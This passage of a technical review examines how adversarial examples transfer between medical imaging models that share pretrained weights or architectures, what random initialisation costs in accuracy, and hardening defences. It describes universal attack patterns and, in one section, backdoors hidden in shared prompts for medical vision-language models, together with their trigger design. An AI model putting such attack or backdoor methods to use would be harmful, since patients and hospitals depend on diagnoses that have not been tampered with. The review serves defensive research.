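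As a control, they added random noise with values spread evenly between −20 and +20, and accuracy barely changed on any of the seven models. This noise was probably weaker than the attack, since many of the pattern's values are at those limits. Shuffling the pattern's own values, as Bortsova and colleagues did, would have been a stricter control. But the difference in strength is unlikely to explain a loss of 85 points.

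The pattern did much less damage on other tissue. Adding it to patches from six other kinds of tumour, including kidney and bladder tumours, lowered accuracy by about 20% across the models. An attacker therefore needs few images, but probably does better if they show the same kind of tissue as the target images.

They also compared the universal pattern with more specialised patterns that they trained to make UNI2-h's classifier give wrong answers. The table gives UNI2-h's accuracy.

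| What the pattern was made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| A single image | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| One class of tissue | 1.4% | 29.8% |
| All nine classes | 14.1% | 12.3% |

An attacker who has one patient's image and wants a wrong answer for it would do best with a pattern made for that image. These figures cover only UNI2-h, so they don't show whether such a pattern would also work on the other six models. The universal pattern suits an attacker who wants to alter many images without computing a new pattern for each one.

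Each of the seven models also served as the surrogate, and the attacks transferred between every pair. Training a pattern on several models in turn made it less damaging to each of those models but more evenly effective against the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which foundation model a hospital uses could therefore train a pattern on several.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such an attack could compromise proprietary diagnostic systems, possibly including FDA-regulated ones, but they didn't test any. All their targets combined a public, frozen model with a linear classifier for single patches, whereas a product may fine-tune the model and would often classify a whole slide from many patches. They expect slide-level diagnoses to get worse too, because these depend on the same features, but they leave testing this to future work. The attacker may also need to know where the software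 cuts a slide into patches, since a fixed pattern could lose its effect if it isn't aligned with them.

### What the seven models have in common

UNI2-h doesn't have the same weights as the six other models, so a common starting point can't explain why the UNI2-h pattern worked on them. Some of the other transfers may have been easier because the models are more closely related. Three of the models come from one company, Bioptimus, and one of these, H0-mini, was trained to imitate another, H-optimus-0.

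Overlapping training slides could account for part of the effect. Wang and colleagues call the models independently trained but don't compare their training archives. The training methods are also similar. Pathology foundation models mostly learn by self-supervision, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and this may lead them to similar features even when the slides differ.

All seven are also vision transformers, which first divide an image into a grid of small squares. The pattern often has a visible grid that lines up with those squares, so the attack probably exploits the architecture to some extent. Testing convolutional networks would have shown how much, but the researchers did not test any. Curl and colleagues also report strong transfer between transformers, but their networks had not learned any medical task, so their figures don't help here.

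Wang and colleagues favour another explanation, that the models have all learned to represent tissue in a similar way. The weaker effect on other tumours fits this, because a pattern that exploited only the grid should work about as well on any tissue. But this evidence is weak, because the task also differed: the models had to tell six tumours apart rather than sort nine classes of bowel tissue.

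In the main 2021 experiment, ImageNet pre-training helped the attacker on every kind of image except lymph-node patches. Perhaps ImageNet features matter little for stained tissue, while models pre-trained on tissue retain shared features that they use. If so, pathology was an exception only because ImageNet was the wrong pre-training for it. But the 2021 and 2025 experiments differ too much to establish this. The 2025 attack used a much larger budget, and its targets kept all their pre-trained features because their backbones were frozen.

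### Attacks on systems built from CLIP

CLIP, a general vision model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, inspired several medical models that match scans with written reports or descriptions.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, used CLIP's public backbones to attack more than 20 systems built on CLIP. The systems worked on photographs, in which they outlined or detected objects, or about which they wrote captions or answered questions. None was medical. The attack turned the features of every small image region away from their original direction in all layers of the backbone, with a budget of 8 out of 255.

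The attack worked even when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. With a transformer as the surrogate, it reduced the segmentation score of one system with a ResNet-50 encoder from 51.8 to 8.8 out of 100. Question answering was less affected, perhaps because such systems can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. One system's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 37.6%.

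Hu and colleagues then repeated the attack with surrogates that had the same architecture as the CLIP encoder but had been trained to classify images. These attacks transferred much less well. For attacking systems built on CLIP, a surrogate with CLIP's training therefore seems more useful than one with only the same architecture. Pre-training also mattered more than architecture in the 2021 retinal results.

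*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports much less success against separately trained models. The attack changes both which parts of an image a transformer relates to each other and the features it produces. In a test that matches photographs with captions, it kept the correct caption out of first place for 99% of photographs against the CLIP model used to compute it. The rate was only 2% and 6% against two models trained separately from CLIP, and 6% against a convolutional CLIP.

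That last figure may be lower than the strong transfer Hu and colleagues found between CLIP architectures because the attacks differed. Hu and colleagues disturbed every layer and randomly resized the image during the attack, which helps transfer, while Silva and colleagues changed the attention only in the last layer. The budgets may have differed too. A low transfer rate for one attack therefore doesn't show that a target is safe from a better attack.

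### A medical system built on Segment Anything

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests an attack on a medical system built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained to outline objects in photographs. Other researchers had adapted SAM to outline organs in abdominal CT scans. The attacker had the public SAM but no CT scans for training a surrogate and no knowledge of the task.

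Adapting SAM to CT changes how it reacts to pixels, so a change computed on the public model is partly wrong for the medical one. In simplified form, the two gradients are

$$g_{public} = v \prod_{i=1}^{m} J_i \qquad\qquad g_{medical} = v \prod_{i=1}^{m} (J_i + H_i)$$

where v is the direction in which the attacker wants to push the final features, Jᵢ describes how layer i of the public model responds to small changes, and Hᵢ is what fine-tuning added to that response. The attacker can compute every J but doesn't know any H. Xia and colleagues replaced the unknown terms with random noise in proportion to J, which favours changes that work on many possible fine-tuned versions. They also started each attack from a universal pattern that they had computed on 20,000 ordinary photographs.

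The table gives the Dice score, which measures how well the model's outlines overlap with the correct ones. A perfect score is 100. The budget was 10 out of 255.

| Attack computed on the public SAM | Dice score of the medical model |
|---|---|
| None | 81.9 |
| Standard iterative attack | 40.8 |
| Standard attack with the universal starting pattern | 37.5 |
| Standard attack with allowance for fine-tuning | 6.3 |
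| Both additions | 5.2 |

The standard attack alone halved the score. Almost all of the further damage came from making the attack account for fine-tuning. The difference between CT scans and photographs therefore gave the medical model some protection, but only until the attacker planned for it. The results varied little when the researchers repeated the attacks five times on a subset of the images.

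The developers of this medical model adapted SAM's encoder with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the public weights. Full fine-tuning might have moved the model further from SAM. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical segmentation models on altered images and found that performance dropped nearly twice as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. But the alterations seem to have been ordinary flaws in image quality, so the result may not apply to adversarial attacks.

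Xia and colleagues didn't attack an independently trained model, but another study allows a rough comparison. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) trained six networks from random weights on three-dimensional scans, including abdominal CT scans from the same public challenge. With a budget of 8 out of 255, PGD lowered the Dice score of the surrogate, a convolutional network called UNet, by 43.7 points. The other five networks lost an average of only 1.3 points, hardly more than the 0.7 points lost to random noise.

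A standard attack lowered the performance of a model that shared SAM's weights by 41 points, but barely affected models that shared only a task and training scans. This would be expected if shared weights make attacks transfer, but weights were not the only difference. The six networks of Malik and colleagues also had different architectures and processed whole volumes, while the SAM version worked on two-dimensional images.

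Independent training didn't protect those networks against every attack either. A method that alters the fine and coarse patterns in a scan, instead of limiting the change to each pixel, lowered the other five networks' scores by 43.4 points on average. On the abdominal scans, its images were also closer to the originals than PGD's were, by a standard measure of visual similarity.

Malik and colleagues also report that SAM-Med3D, a foundation model for three-dimensional scans, resisted transfer attacks better than the smaller networks. This is encouraging for hospitals whose attackers have only unrelated models, but it is little evidence of how the model would fare against an attacker who starts from SAM-Med3D itself.

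Attacks may face further obstacles on deployed services. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) computed attacks on SAM and tried them on non-medical variants of the model, with mixed success. An online SAM service was harder to fool than the laboratory models, possibly because it processes images before analysing them, but this was an informal check on a few pictures.

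### Backdoors hidden in prompts

Shared models can also spread backdoors. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model already has, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor in advance by tampering with a component that the hospital will use. The model then works normally until an image contains a secret trigger. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in learned prompts, which are small, easily shared sets of numbers that adapt a frozen medical vision-language model to a task. The trigger combined faint noise with a small patch in the corner of the image. When the researchers moved a prompt and its trigger from MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, to BioMedCLIP, which learned from a wider range of medical images, the backdoor was almost as effective as one made for BioMedCLIP. A backdoor moved from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP lost much of its effect. This may be because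 BioMedCLIP is easier to compromise, since a much cruder backdoor trained directly on each model succeeded in 94–100% of cases on BioMedCLIP and 28–51% on MedCLIP. These results show that a hospital should be careful about where it gets its prompts, but they do not show how well adversarial examples would transfer between the two models.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment with medical backbones by comparing systems that share one with systems trained independently for the same task. Recent studies of attacks on medical vision-language models don't make this comparison. For example, *When Background Matters* (2026) reports a transferable attack that made one such model misclassify more than 90% of 100 chest X-rays, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of a shared backbone.

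The pathology study comes closest to testing whether medical foundation models repeat the pattern, because it lets us compare cases where the attacker and target share the exact foundation model with cases where they share only the general type. Using a different foundation model from the attacker's helps somewhat, but the classifier is still wrong half the time, which makes it useless. All seven models had been pre-trained on pathology images, so the study can't show whether classifiers without that pre-training would have been safer.

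Researchers could test this on the same bowel-tissue patches by training pairs of transformers, with both models in a pair starting from random weights, ImageNet weights or a pathology foundation model. They would train the two models on different patients, then attack one with adversarial examples made on the other. The attack budgets should include the 2.5 brightness steps used in the 2021 experiment. If attacks transferred as well between the randomly initialised transformers as between the pre-trained ones, the widespread use of one foundation model would add little to the risk.

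For organ segmentation, a useful first test would take far fewer resources. Researchers could run the altered CT scans that caused the SAM-based model to fail through a segmentation network trained on the same scans as that model, but without SAM's weights.

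## What random initialisation or a custom architecture costs

A developer can avoid starting from the same weights as an attacker by initialising the network randomly, and can avoid using the same architecture by designing a new one. Bortsova and colleagues recommend either step only if it doesn't make the system much less accurate or much slower to build. The loss of accuracy and the added development time depend mostly on the number of training images and the type of network, but also on how carefully the developer trains it.

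### Accuracy in the attack studies

Two of the medical attack studies trained the same architectures from both random and ImageNet pre-trained weights and reported the models' performance on unaltered images. The figures from Bortsova and colleagues (2021) are AUCs averaged over Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and those from Minagi and colleagues (2022) are accuracies for Inception-v3.

| Study | Task | Images | ImageNet weights | Random weights |
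|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bortsova | Retinal photographs | 39,030 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Bortsova | Retinal photographs | 3,906 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Bortsova | Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | 43,657 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bortsova | Chest X-rays, 14 conditions | 3,989 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Bortsova | Lymph-node patches | 147,456 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bortsova | Lymph-node patches | 14,892 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Minagi | Skin lesions, seven types | 7,000 | 87.7% | 79.2% |
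| Minagi | Retinal scans, four types | 7,840 | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Minagi | Chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 1,800 | 97.6% | 97.8% |

Random weights clearly reduced performance on retinal photographs and skin lesions. On skin lesions, the randomly initialised model misclassified about 256 more of the 3,015 test photographs than the pre-trained one. In the other two tasks that Minagi and colleagues tested, the difference was about seven of 3,360 retinal scans and one of 540 X-rays.

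Training from random weights on a small dataset doesn't always reduce accuracy much. The pneumonia models had only 1,800 training images, but both classified more than 97% of the test X-rays correctly, so the task was probably easy enough to learn from scratch. Diabetic retinopathy is harder because its signs include tiny red dots in a large photograph.

### Why the retinal loss may be overstated

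Raghu and colleagues made the same comparison in 2019 on a larger private collection of retinal photographs. The table gives the AUC of ResNet-50 for different numbers of training photographs.

| Training photographs | ImageNet weights | Random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.946 | 0.922 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.015 |
| 50,000 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.001 |
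| About 250,000 | 0.967 | 0.964 | 0.003 |

These drops in performance are far smaller than those in the 2021 study by Bortsova and colleagues, although both studies involved detecting moderate or worse retinopathy. Using random weights lowered performance by 0.27 in that study, with about 4,000 photographs, and by 0.024 in the study by Raghu and colleagues, with 5,000.

With roughly 40,000 to 50,000 photographs, the pre-trained networks in the two studies scored much closer together (0.94 and 0.957) than the randomly initialised ones (0.86 and 0.953). So the photographs in the 2021 study were good enough to train an accurate model, but the randomly initialised networks did not make full use of them. Noisier labels could have hurt those networks more than the pre-trained ones, and the training settings may also have suited them badly.

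In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each kind of starting weights, and chose a rate three times higher for random weights. They then trained Inception-v3 on about 2,600 photographs from another public retinopathy dataset. The model's agreement with the correct severity grades was 0.835 from random weights and 0.873 from ImageNet weights, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

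That score isn't comparable with an AUC, but such close agreement with the correct grades shows that the network learned the task. A developer who gets poor results from random weights should therefore try other training settings before concluding that ImageNet weights are necessary.

### Which tasks and networks benefit most

Matsoukas and colleagues tested two convolutional networks and two transformers on five medical datasets. Each cell below gives the result when training started from random weights, then from ImageNet weights, averaged over five runs. The distance from ImageNet is a standard statistical measure of how much a dataset's images differ from ImageNet's.

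| Dataset and measure | Images | Distance from ImageNet | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs (agreement) | 3,662 | 160 | 0.835 / 0.873 | 0.845 / 0.888 | 0.689 / 0.906 | 0.684 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms (AUC) | 10,239 | 155 | 0.923 / 0.939 | 0.919 / 0.957 | 0.898 / 0.961 | 0.907 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions (recall) | 25,331 | 141 | 0.668 / 0.758 | 0.664 / 0.795 | 0.597 / 0.833 | 0.576 / 0.824 |
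| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 224,316 | 181 | 0.794 / 0.797 | 0.796 / 0.800 | 0.780 / 0.805 | 0.740 / 0.792 |
| Lymph-node patches (AUC) | 327,680 | 202 | 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.936 / 0.968 | 0.921 / 0.962 |

Random weights lower performance by at most 0.012 when a convolutional network is trained on hundreds of thousands of images. For transformers (the two columns on the right), the drop is between 0.025 and 0.248. Convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. Transformers have to learn more of this from data, and Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that even the largest public medical datasets may be too small for DeiT to learn better features than those from ImageNet.

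They conclude that pre-training helps most when the dataset is small and resembles ImageNet. But the two largest datasets are also the two least like ImageNet, so these results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of resemblance. Pre-training helped more with skin lesions than with mammograms, even though there were more than twice as many skin lesion images, which is some evidence that resemblance matters on its own. However, the two tasks use different measures, and telling nine categories of lesion apart may be harder, which could also explain the difference.

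*Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) instead distinguishes colour images, on which ImageNet weights have given good results, from grey-scale images, for which their value is in doubt. The results from Matsoukas and colleagues don't fit this distinction well. ImageNet weights helped every network on mammograms, which are grey-scale, but Inception-v3 gained almost nothing from them on the coloured lymph-node patches.

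Some of the benefit may also be available without ImageNet features. When Raghu and colleagues gave ResNet-50 random weights scaled to match the ImageNet weights, it reached an AUC of 0.944 with 10,000 retinal photographs, compared with 0.933 from ordinary random weights and 0.948 from the ImageNet weights. This method needs no extra training, but it isn't reliable. When Matsoukas and colleagues tried it on Inception-v3, the model did worse than with ordinary random weights on four of the five datasets and no better on the fifth.

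### Training time

A randomly initialised network needs longer training than a pre-trained one, so comparing them after the same short training schedule favours pre-training. Minagi and colleagues trained their randomly initialised networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images), six times as many as for fine-tuning. They suggest that random weights may be unrealistic for developers who want high accuracy with little computation.

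In *From pre-training to downstream performance*, Krones (2026) trained every network for only 30 epochs on the 14 conditions in ChestX-ray14, on the view that fine-tuning should be brief. ResNet50 reached an AUC of 0.751 from random weights and 0.803 from ImageNet weights. This 0.052 gap is larger than the 0.03 that Bortsova and colleagues found on the same dataset, although Krones had more training images.

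The loss is larger still in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026). The paper is mainly about training methods that protect patients' privacy, but it also includes ordinary training of ConvNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network, on five chest X-ray datasets. The network's average AUC was 0.639 when training started from random weights and 0.846 when it started from ImageNet weights.

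They trained for only 20 epochs at a single low learning rate, which suits a pre-trained network better than a randomly initialised one. On ChestX-ray14, the randomly initialised network scored 0.529, barely better than chance, even with 77,870 training X-rays. The older networks in the other studies reached about 0.75 from random weights on the same dataset, so most of the gap probably comes from the training schedule.

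Longer training on a small dataset also takes less computation than it sounds. Minagi and colleagues' 300 epochs on 7,000 skin photographs come to 2.1 million images processed, slightly fewer than the 2.3 million in one of Krones's 30-epoch runs, which needed a single graphics card. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company building a medical product could easily afford either. The bigger problem on skin lesions is that the model was still 8.5 points less accurate after 300 epochs.

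### Pre-training on medical images instead

Developers can also pre-train on medical images instead of ImageNet. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pre-trained ConvNeXt-Small on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which researchers can obtain, and then fine-tuned it on each of their five datasets. The average AUC was 0.871, compared with 0.846 from ImageNet weights. The gain was largest on the dataset with the fewest training images (12,000), where the AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.943.

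A developer can switch from ImageNet weights to medical ones and gain accuracy, but if he downloads the medical weights, an attacker can download them too. Those weights may also derive from ImageNet. According to *DINO-MX* (2025), many medical foundation models still build on weights from natural images, because training a large model from scratch on medical data takes too much computing power. A developer who switches to medical weights for security would have to check which weights the medical model's training started from.

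Attackers can't download weights that a developer pre-trains and keeps private. The pre-training can be self-supervised, so it doesn't require more labelled images. Krones tested self-supervised pre-training with ViT-small, a transformer. The table gives the AUC on ChestX-ray14 and on X-rays from three other sources not used in training. The first column of results covers 14 conditions and the others cover five, so only figures within a column are comparable.

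| Network | Starting point for fine-tuning | ChestX-ray14 | VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | PadChest (Spain) | CheXpert (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Random weights | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.689 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.712 |
| ViT-small | Random weights | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ViT-small | ImageNet | 0.778 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| ViT-small | Self-supervised on ChestX-ray14 | 0.802 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 0.736 |
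| ViT-small | Self-supervised on MIMIC X-rays | 0.797 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| ViT-small | Labelled MIMIC X-rays | 0.723 | 0.655 | 0.837 | 0.695 |

The networks in the three bottom rows all started from random weights, so they contain nothing from ImageNet. With self-supervised pre-training on chest X-rays, the transformer matched the best ImageNet network on ChestX-ray14 and outperformed it on the other three datasets. Labelled pre-training on the same MIMIC X-rays helped much less.

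Krones describes the ChestX-ray14 pre-training set in two ways, as 100,000 images and as the training and validation images, which total only 86,524. If the 100,000 figure is right, pre-training included at least 13,476 test images, though without their labels. This could have raised the network's score on ChestX-ray14 but not on the other datasets.

The pre-training images need to match the task. When Krones pre-trained the transformer on retinal scans or chest CT, it reached AUCs of 0.774 and 0.757 on ChestX-ray14, slightly below the 0.778 from ImageNet pre-training. Krones also recommends using at least 100,000 images. In a shorter trial with MIMIC X-rays, the AUC was 0.777 after pre-training on 50,000 images, 0.792 after 100,000 and 0.801 after 250,000. The full pre-training took 1,000 epochs on four graphics cards and processed about 44 times as many images as the fine-tuning that followed.

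A company with a large archive can train a model from scratch, but a hospital with 4,000 scans doesn't have enough images. Adding a public collection would improve accuracy, but an attacker could pre-train a surrogate model on the same collection.

Nobody seems to have tested whether private pre-training makes attacks transfer less well. Minagi and colleagues suggested self-supervised pre-training on medical images as a remedy in 2022 but didn't try it. It may not work, since attacks on one pathology foundation model also damaged six others with different weights.

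### What a custom architecture costs

The 2021 experiment included no custom architecture, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from Raghu and colleagues, who designed a family of small convolutional networks called CBR. Each network has four or five layers of the same simple kind, and the networks also differ in the number and size of their filters.

The table compares them with ResNet-50. The X-ray figures are averages calculated from the published AUCs for five conditions in CheXpert.

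| Network and starting weights | Parameters | Retina, about 250,000 images | Retina, 5,000 images | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.6 million | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.832 |
| ResNet-50, random | 23.6 million | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.835 |
| CBR-LargeT, random | 8.5 million | 0.962 | 0.936 | 0.842 |
| CBR-LargeW, random | 8.4 million | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.825 |
| CBR-Small, random | 2.1 million | 0.957 | – | 0.830 |
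| CBR-Tiny, random | 1.1 million | 0.958 | – | 0.823 |

With a large dataset, the custom networks scored at most 0.010 lower than a pre-trained ResNet-50 on retinal photographs. On X-rays, one of them did slightly better than ResNet-50, and the smallest came within 0.01 of it. These results required no tuning for the individual task.

The results with 5,000 photographs matter more for developers with little data. When trained from random weights, the two larger custom networks outperformed ResNet-50 and came within 0.010 of the pre-trained ResNet-50. Raghu and colleagues attribute this to the size of ResNet-50, which was designed for a million training images. Random weights may therefore be practical with a small network when they aren't with a standard one. This evidence comes from one private retinal dataset, and nobody seems to have checked whether it holds for skin lesions, where random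 weights reduced the standard networks' performance more.

Public ImageNet weights don't fit a custom network. A developer could pre-train the network on ImageNet instead. Raghu and colleagues did this with small networks, but it improved AUC on retinal photographs by no more than 0.003, even when training on only 5,000 photographs. Pre-training would also bring back features that the attacker's surrogate may share.

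They also tried a compromise that keeps the ImageNet weights in the lower part of ResNet-50 and replaces the upper part with a slimmer, randomly initialised one. This network was as accurate as a fully pre-trained one and learned as quickly. It looks less promising for security, because networks retain most of their ImageNet features in the lower part. In another version, they filled only the first layer with edge detectors computed from a formula, which worked as well as a pre-trained first layer. This version uses no downloaded weights, but the computed filters resemble those that ImageNet networks learn, so an attack might still exploit them.

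The extra working time is harder to estimate, and none of these studies reports how long the design work took. A CBR network is easy to write because it repeats one standard building block, but a developer would have to train several versions. An automated architecture search does the same on a larger scale, and the computing it needs grows with the number of candidates it trains. A custom transformer would probably take the most work and computing, because transformers lose the most without pre-training and the developer would have to do that pre-training.

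The closest evidence on how well a custom architecture protects a model comes from 2021 tests in which the attacker's surrogate used one of two public architectures, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, and the target used the other. When the surrogate had the more damaging starting weights, this mismatch raised the AUC of pre-trained targets under attack by 0.24 on retinal photographs, 0.19 on X-rays and 0.14 on lymph-node patches. For randomly initialised targets, the increases were 0.11, 0.16 and 0.28, respectively. Unlike random weights, a different architecture helped on all three kinds of image. A custom network might protect better because the attacker can't guess its architecture, but it might not, since a CBR network is built from the same kind of layers as the two public ones.

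### How often attacks would have to happen

Against an attacker who matches both the architecture and the starting weights, random weights are the better choice on retinal photographs once about 15% of the images are altered. If the attacker instead uses a different architecture from the target's but picks the starting weights that make the surrogate more damaging, the AUC is 0.24 for a pre-trained retinal target and 0.55 for a randomly initialised one. Against the pre-trained target, the attacker would pick a pre-trained surrogate, because a randomly initialised surrogate leaves the AUC at 0.86.

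Let c be the AUC that random weights cost on unaltered images and g the AUC that they gain on altered ones. An error on an altered image may also do more harm than an ordinary error, so let k be how many times worse it is. Random weights become the better choice when the share of altered images exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{c}{c + k\,g}$$

For retinal photographs with k = 1, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.31), or about 21%. The thresholds in the table are calculated from the published averages. Bortsova and colleagues do not report them.

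| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AUC, ImageNet → random | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| Worst-case AUC under attack, ImageNet → random | 0.24 → 0.55 | 0.50 → 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.69 |
| Threshold if all errors are equally harmful (k = 1) | 21% | 18% | None |
| Threshold if errors on altered images are ten times worse (k = 10) | 2.5% | 2.1% | None |

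For lymph-node patches, no share of altered images would justify random weights, because they gain nothing on clean images and make attacks more damaging. For the other two image types, the choice depends on how the model is used. A hospital that sorts its own archive has practically no altered images and should keep the ImageNet weights. For an insurer, if one clinic in fifty is dishonest and alters every photograph it sends, and all clinics send equally many, 2% of the photographs are altered. Random weights would then be the better choice for retinal photographs only if an error caused by fraud cost the insurer about 13 times as much as an ordinary one.

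AUCs don't strictly average in this way, so the thresholds are only a guide. They are also very sensitive to c, the loss in AUC on clean images. If a developer could train a randomly initialised retinal network as well as Raghu and colleagues did with 50,000 photographs, c would be 0.004 instead of 0.08, and the threshold for k = 1 would fall from 21% to 1.3%. This assumes that the better network would resist attacks equally well, but its extra accuracy might make attacks transfer better.

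The 0.31 gain in AUC on retinal photographs may also matter less in practice than its size suggests. Random weights turn a model that is usually wrong about altered photographs into one that is close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.55. Such a model offers little protection against someone who can submit many claims.

The case for pre-training is stronger when a hospital has few images. In the test with a tenth of the data, random weights lowered clean AUC on retinal photographs by 0.27 and raised AUC under attack from a different architecture by 0.15, so the threshold for k = 1 is 64%, compared with 83% for X-rays. (That test included only surrogates with the same kind of starting weights as the target, so the attacker could not choose the kind.) On lymph-node patches there was no trade-off, because random weights raised AUC by 0.02 on unaltered patches and by 0.04 under attack.

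## Whether pre-trained weights can be kept and hardened

A developer who keeps ImageNet weights for their accuracy has to make the model harder to fool in some other way. The main method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images with their correct labels. It looks for weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

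For each training image x, the inner part finds the change δ, within the perturbation budget ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the training images. Ordinary training is the special case where ε is zero.

Nobody can compute the worst change exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. They have to repeat this throughout training, because every update to the weights affects which changes do the most damage. With 20 PGD steps, each update takes about 21 gradient computations instead of one.

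Adversarial training can take place during pre-training, fine-tuning or both. Hardened ImageNet weights would take a lot of computation to make, so most hospitals would download them, and an attacker could too. If a hospital hardens its model during fine-tuning, nobody else has the final weights.

### Hardened weights that everyone shares

Hendrycks and colleagues studied hardened pre-training in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019). According to Bortsova and colleagues, all the networks were adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR's small everyday photographs, and the attacker had full access to the networks. Starting from ordinary ImageNet weights didn't improve robustness, but starting from adversarially trained ImageNet weights improved it substantially.

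Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report what happens when a developer downloads hardened weights and then fine-tunes them in the ordinary way. This would be the easiest option for a hospital, but it might undo the hardening.

White-box results also can't show how well hardened weights resist transfer attacks. In 2021, Bortsova and colleagues called this an open question and gave arguments on both sides. If any shared pre-training makes two models' decision boundaries more similar, sharing hardened weights would too, and that similarity could help attackers more than the hardening hinders them. Earlier research had also found adversarial training much less successful against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. This may be because the training can make a model's own gradients misleading, which stops attackers who rely on those gradients but not those who use a surrogate model's. But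 the hardened network would have learned to resist attacks on a much larger and more varied set of images, which could outweigh the extra similarity.

How much an attack raises the target's loss depends on the size of the target's gradient and how well the surrogate's gradient agrees with it. Hardening should make the gradient smaller, while shared weights should improve the agreement. If hardened weights doubled the agreement but cut the gradient to a quarter of its size, an attack would raise the loss half as much as before. If they doubled the agreement but cut the gradient by only a third, the attack would raise the loss a third more than before.

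Researchers could settle the question by comparing how well attacks transfer between two medical models that start from the same hardened weights and between two that start from ordinary ImageNet weights. The next two defences both harden the network after the developer has downloaded it, so they don't resolve the question.

### Hardening a public backbone during fine-tuning

In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) aimed to protect classifiers whose backbone the attacker can download. Several of them also developed AdvEncoder, the 2023 attack that computes a universal perturbation from a public backbone and unrelated photographs.

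They first tried simpler defences on traffic-sign classifiers with ImageNet backbones. To clean the input, they blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded the images in 19 ways, but even at the strongest setting the AdvEncoder attack changed more than 40% of the predictions. Artificial fog and snow lowered clean accuracy by over 50% on average, even at the mildest setting. Removing less important weights barely weakened the attack until 60% of them were gone, and by then accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%.

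Adversarially training only the final layers also failed, as attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. This result matters for hospitals that freeze a foundation model.

Adversarial training of the whole network can destroy the features that made pre-training useful. The researchers' own method, Gen-AF, tries to avoid this in two stages:

1. It fine-tunes the whole network on altered images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the backbone than for the new classifier. An extra term in the loss keeps the distances between the altered images' features similar to those between the originals' features.
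2. It disturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on altered images rises. It then fine-tunes the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness on clean images and freezes the rest.

On STL10, a set of photographs in ten categories, lowering the backbone learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised clean accuracy after the first stage from 24.5% to 77.8%.

The main tests used five universal attacks with a perturbation limit of 10 out of 255 brightness steps. The table shows results for AdvEncoder, averaged over ten backbones pre-trained on ImageNet with different self-supervised methods.

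| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF | Accuracy under attack, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 63.0% | 89.4% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Traffic signs | 89.1% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| 20 ImageNet categories | 71.9% | 79.2% | 71.1% |
| STL10 | 64.0% | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| House numbers | 71.1% | 76.7% | 60.0% |

Without the defence, AdvEncoder changed between 63% and 78% of the answers, depending on the backbone, so Gen-AF clearly helped against this attack.

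The gains in clean accuracy are harder to believe. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a gain of 26 points on animals suggests the ordinary models were a weak baseline. Their backbones may have stayed frozen, for example, while Gen-AF retrained the whole network. With backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, Gen-AF lowered average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 85%. One model's accuracy on STL10 fell from 83.2% to 60.6%.

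The attacker in these tests knew the public backbone but didn't adapt to the defence. All five attacks were also universal, meaning they applied the same change to every image, and a change computed for one image can do more damage to that image.

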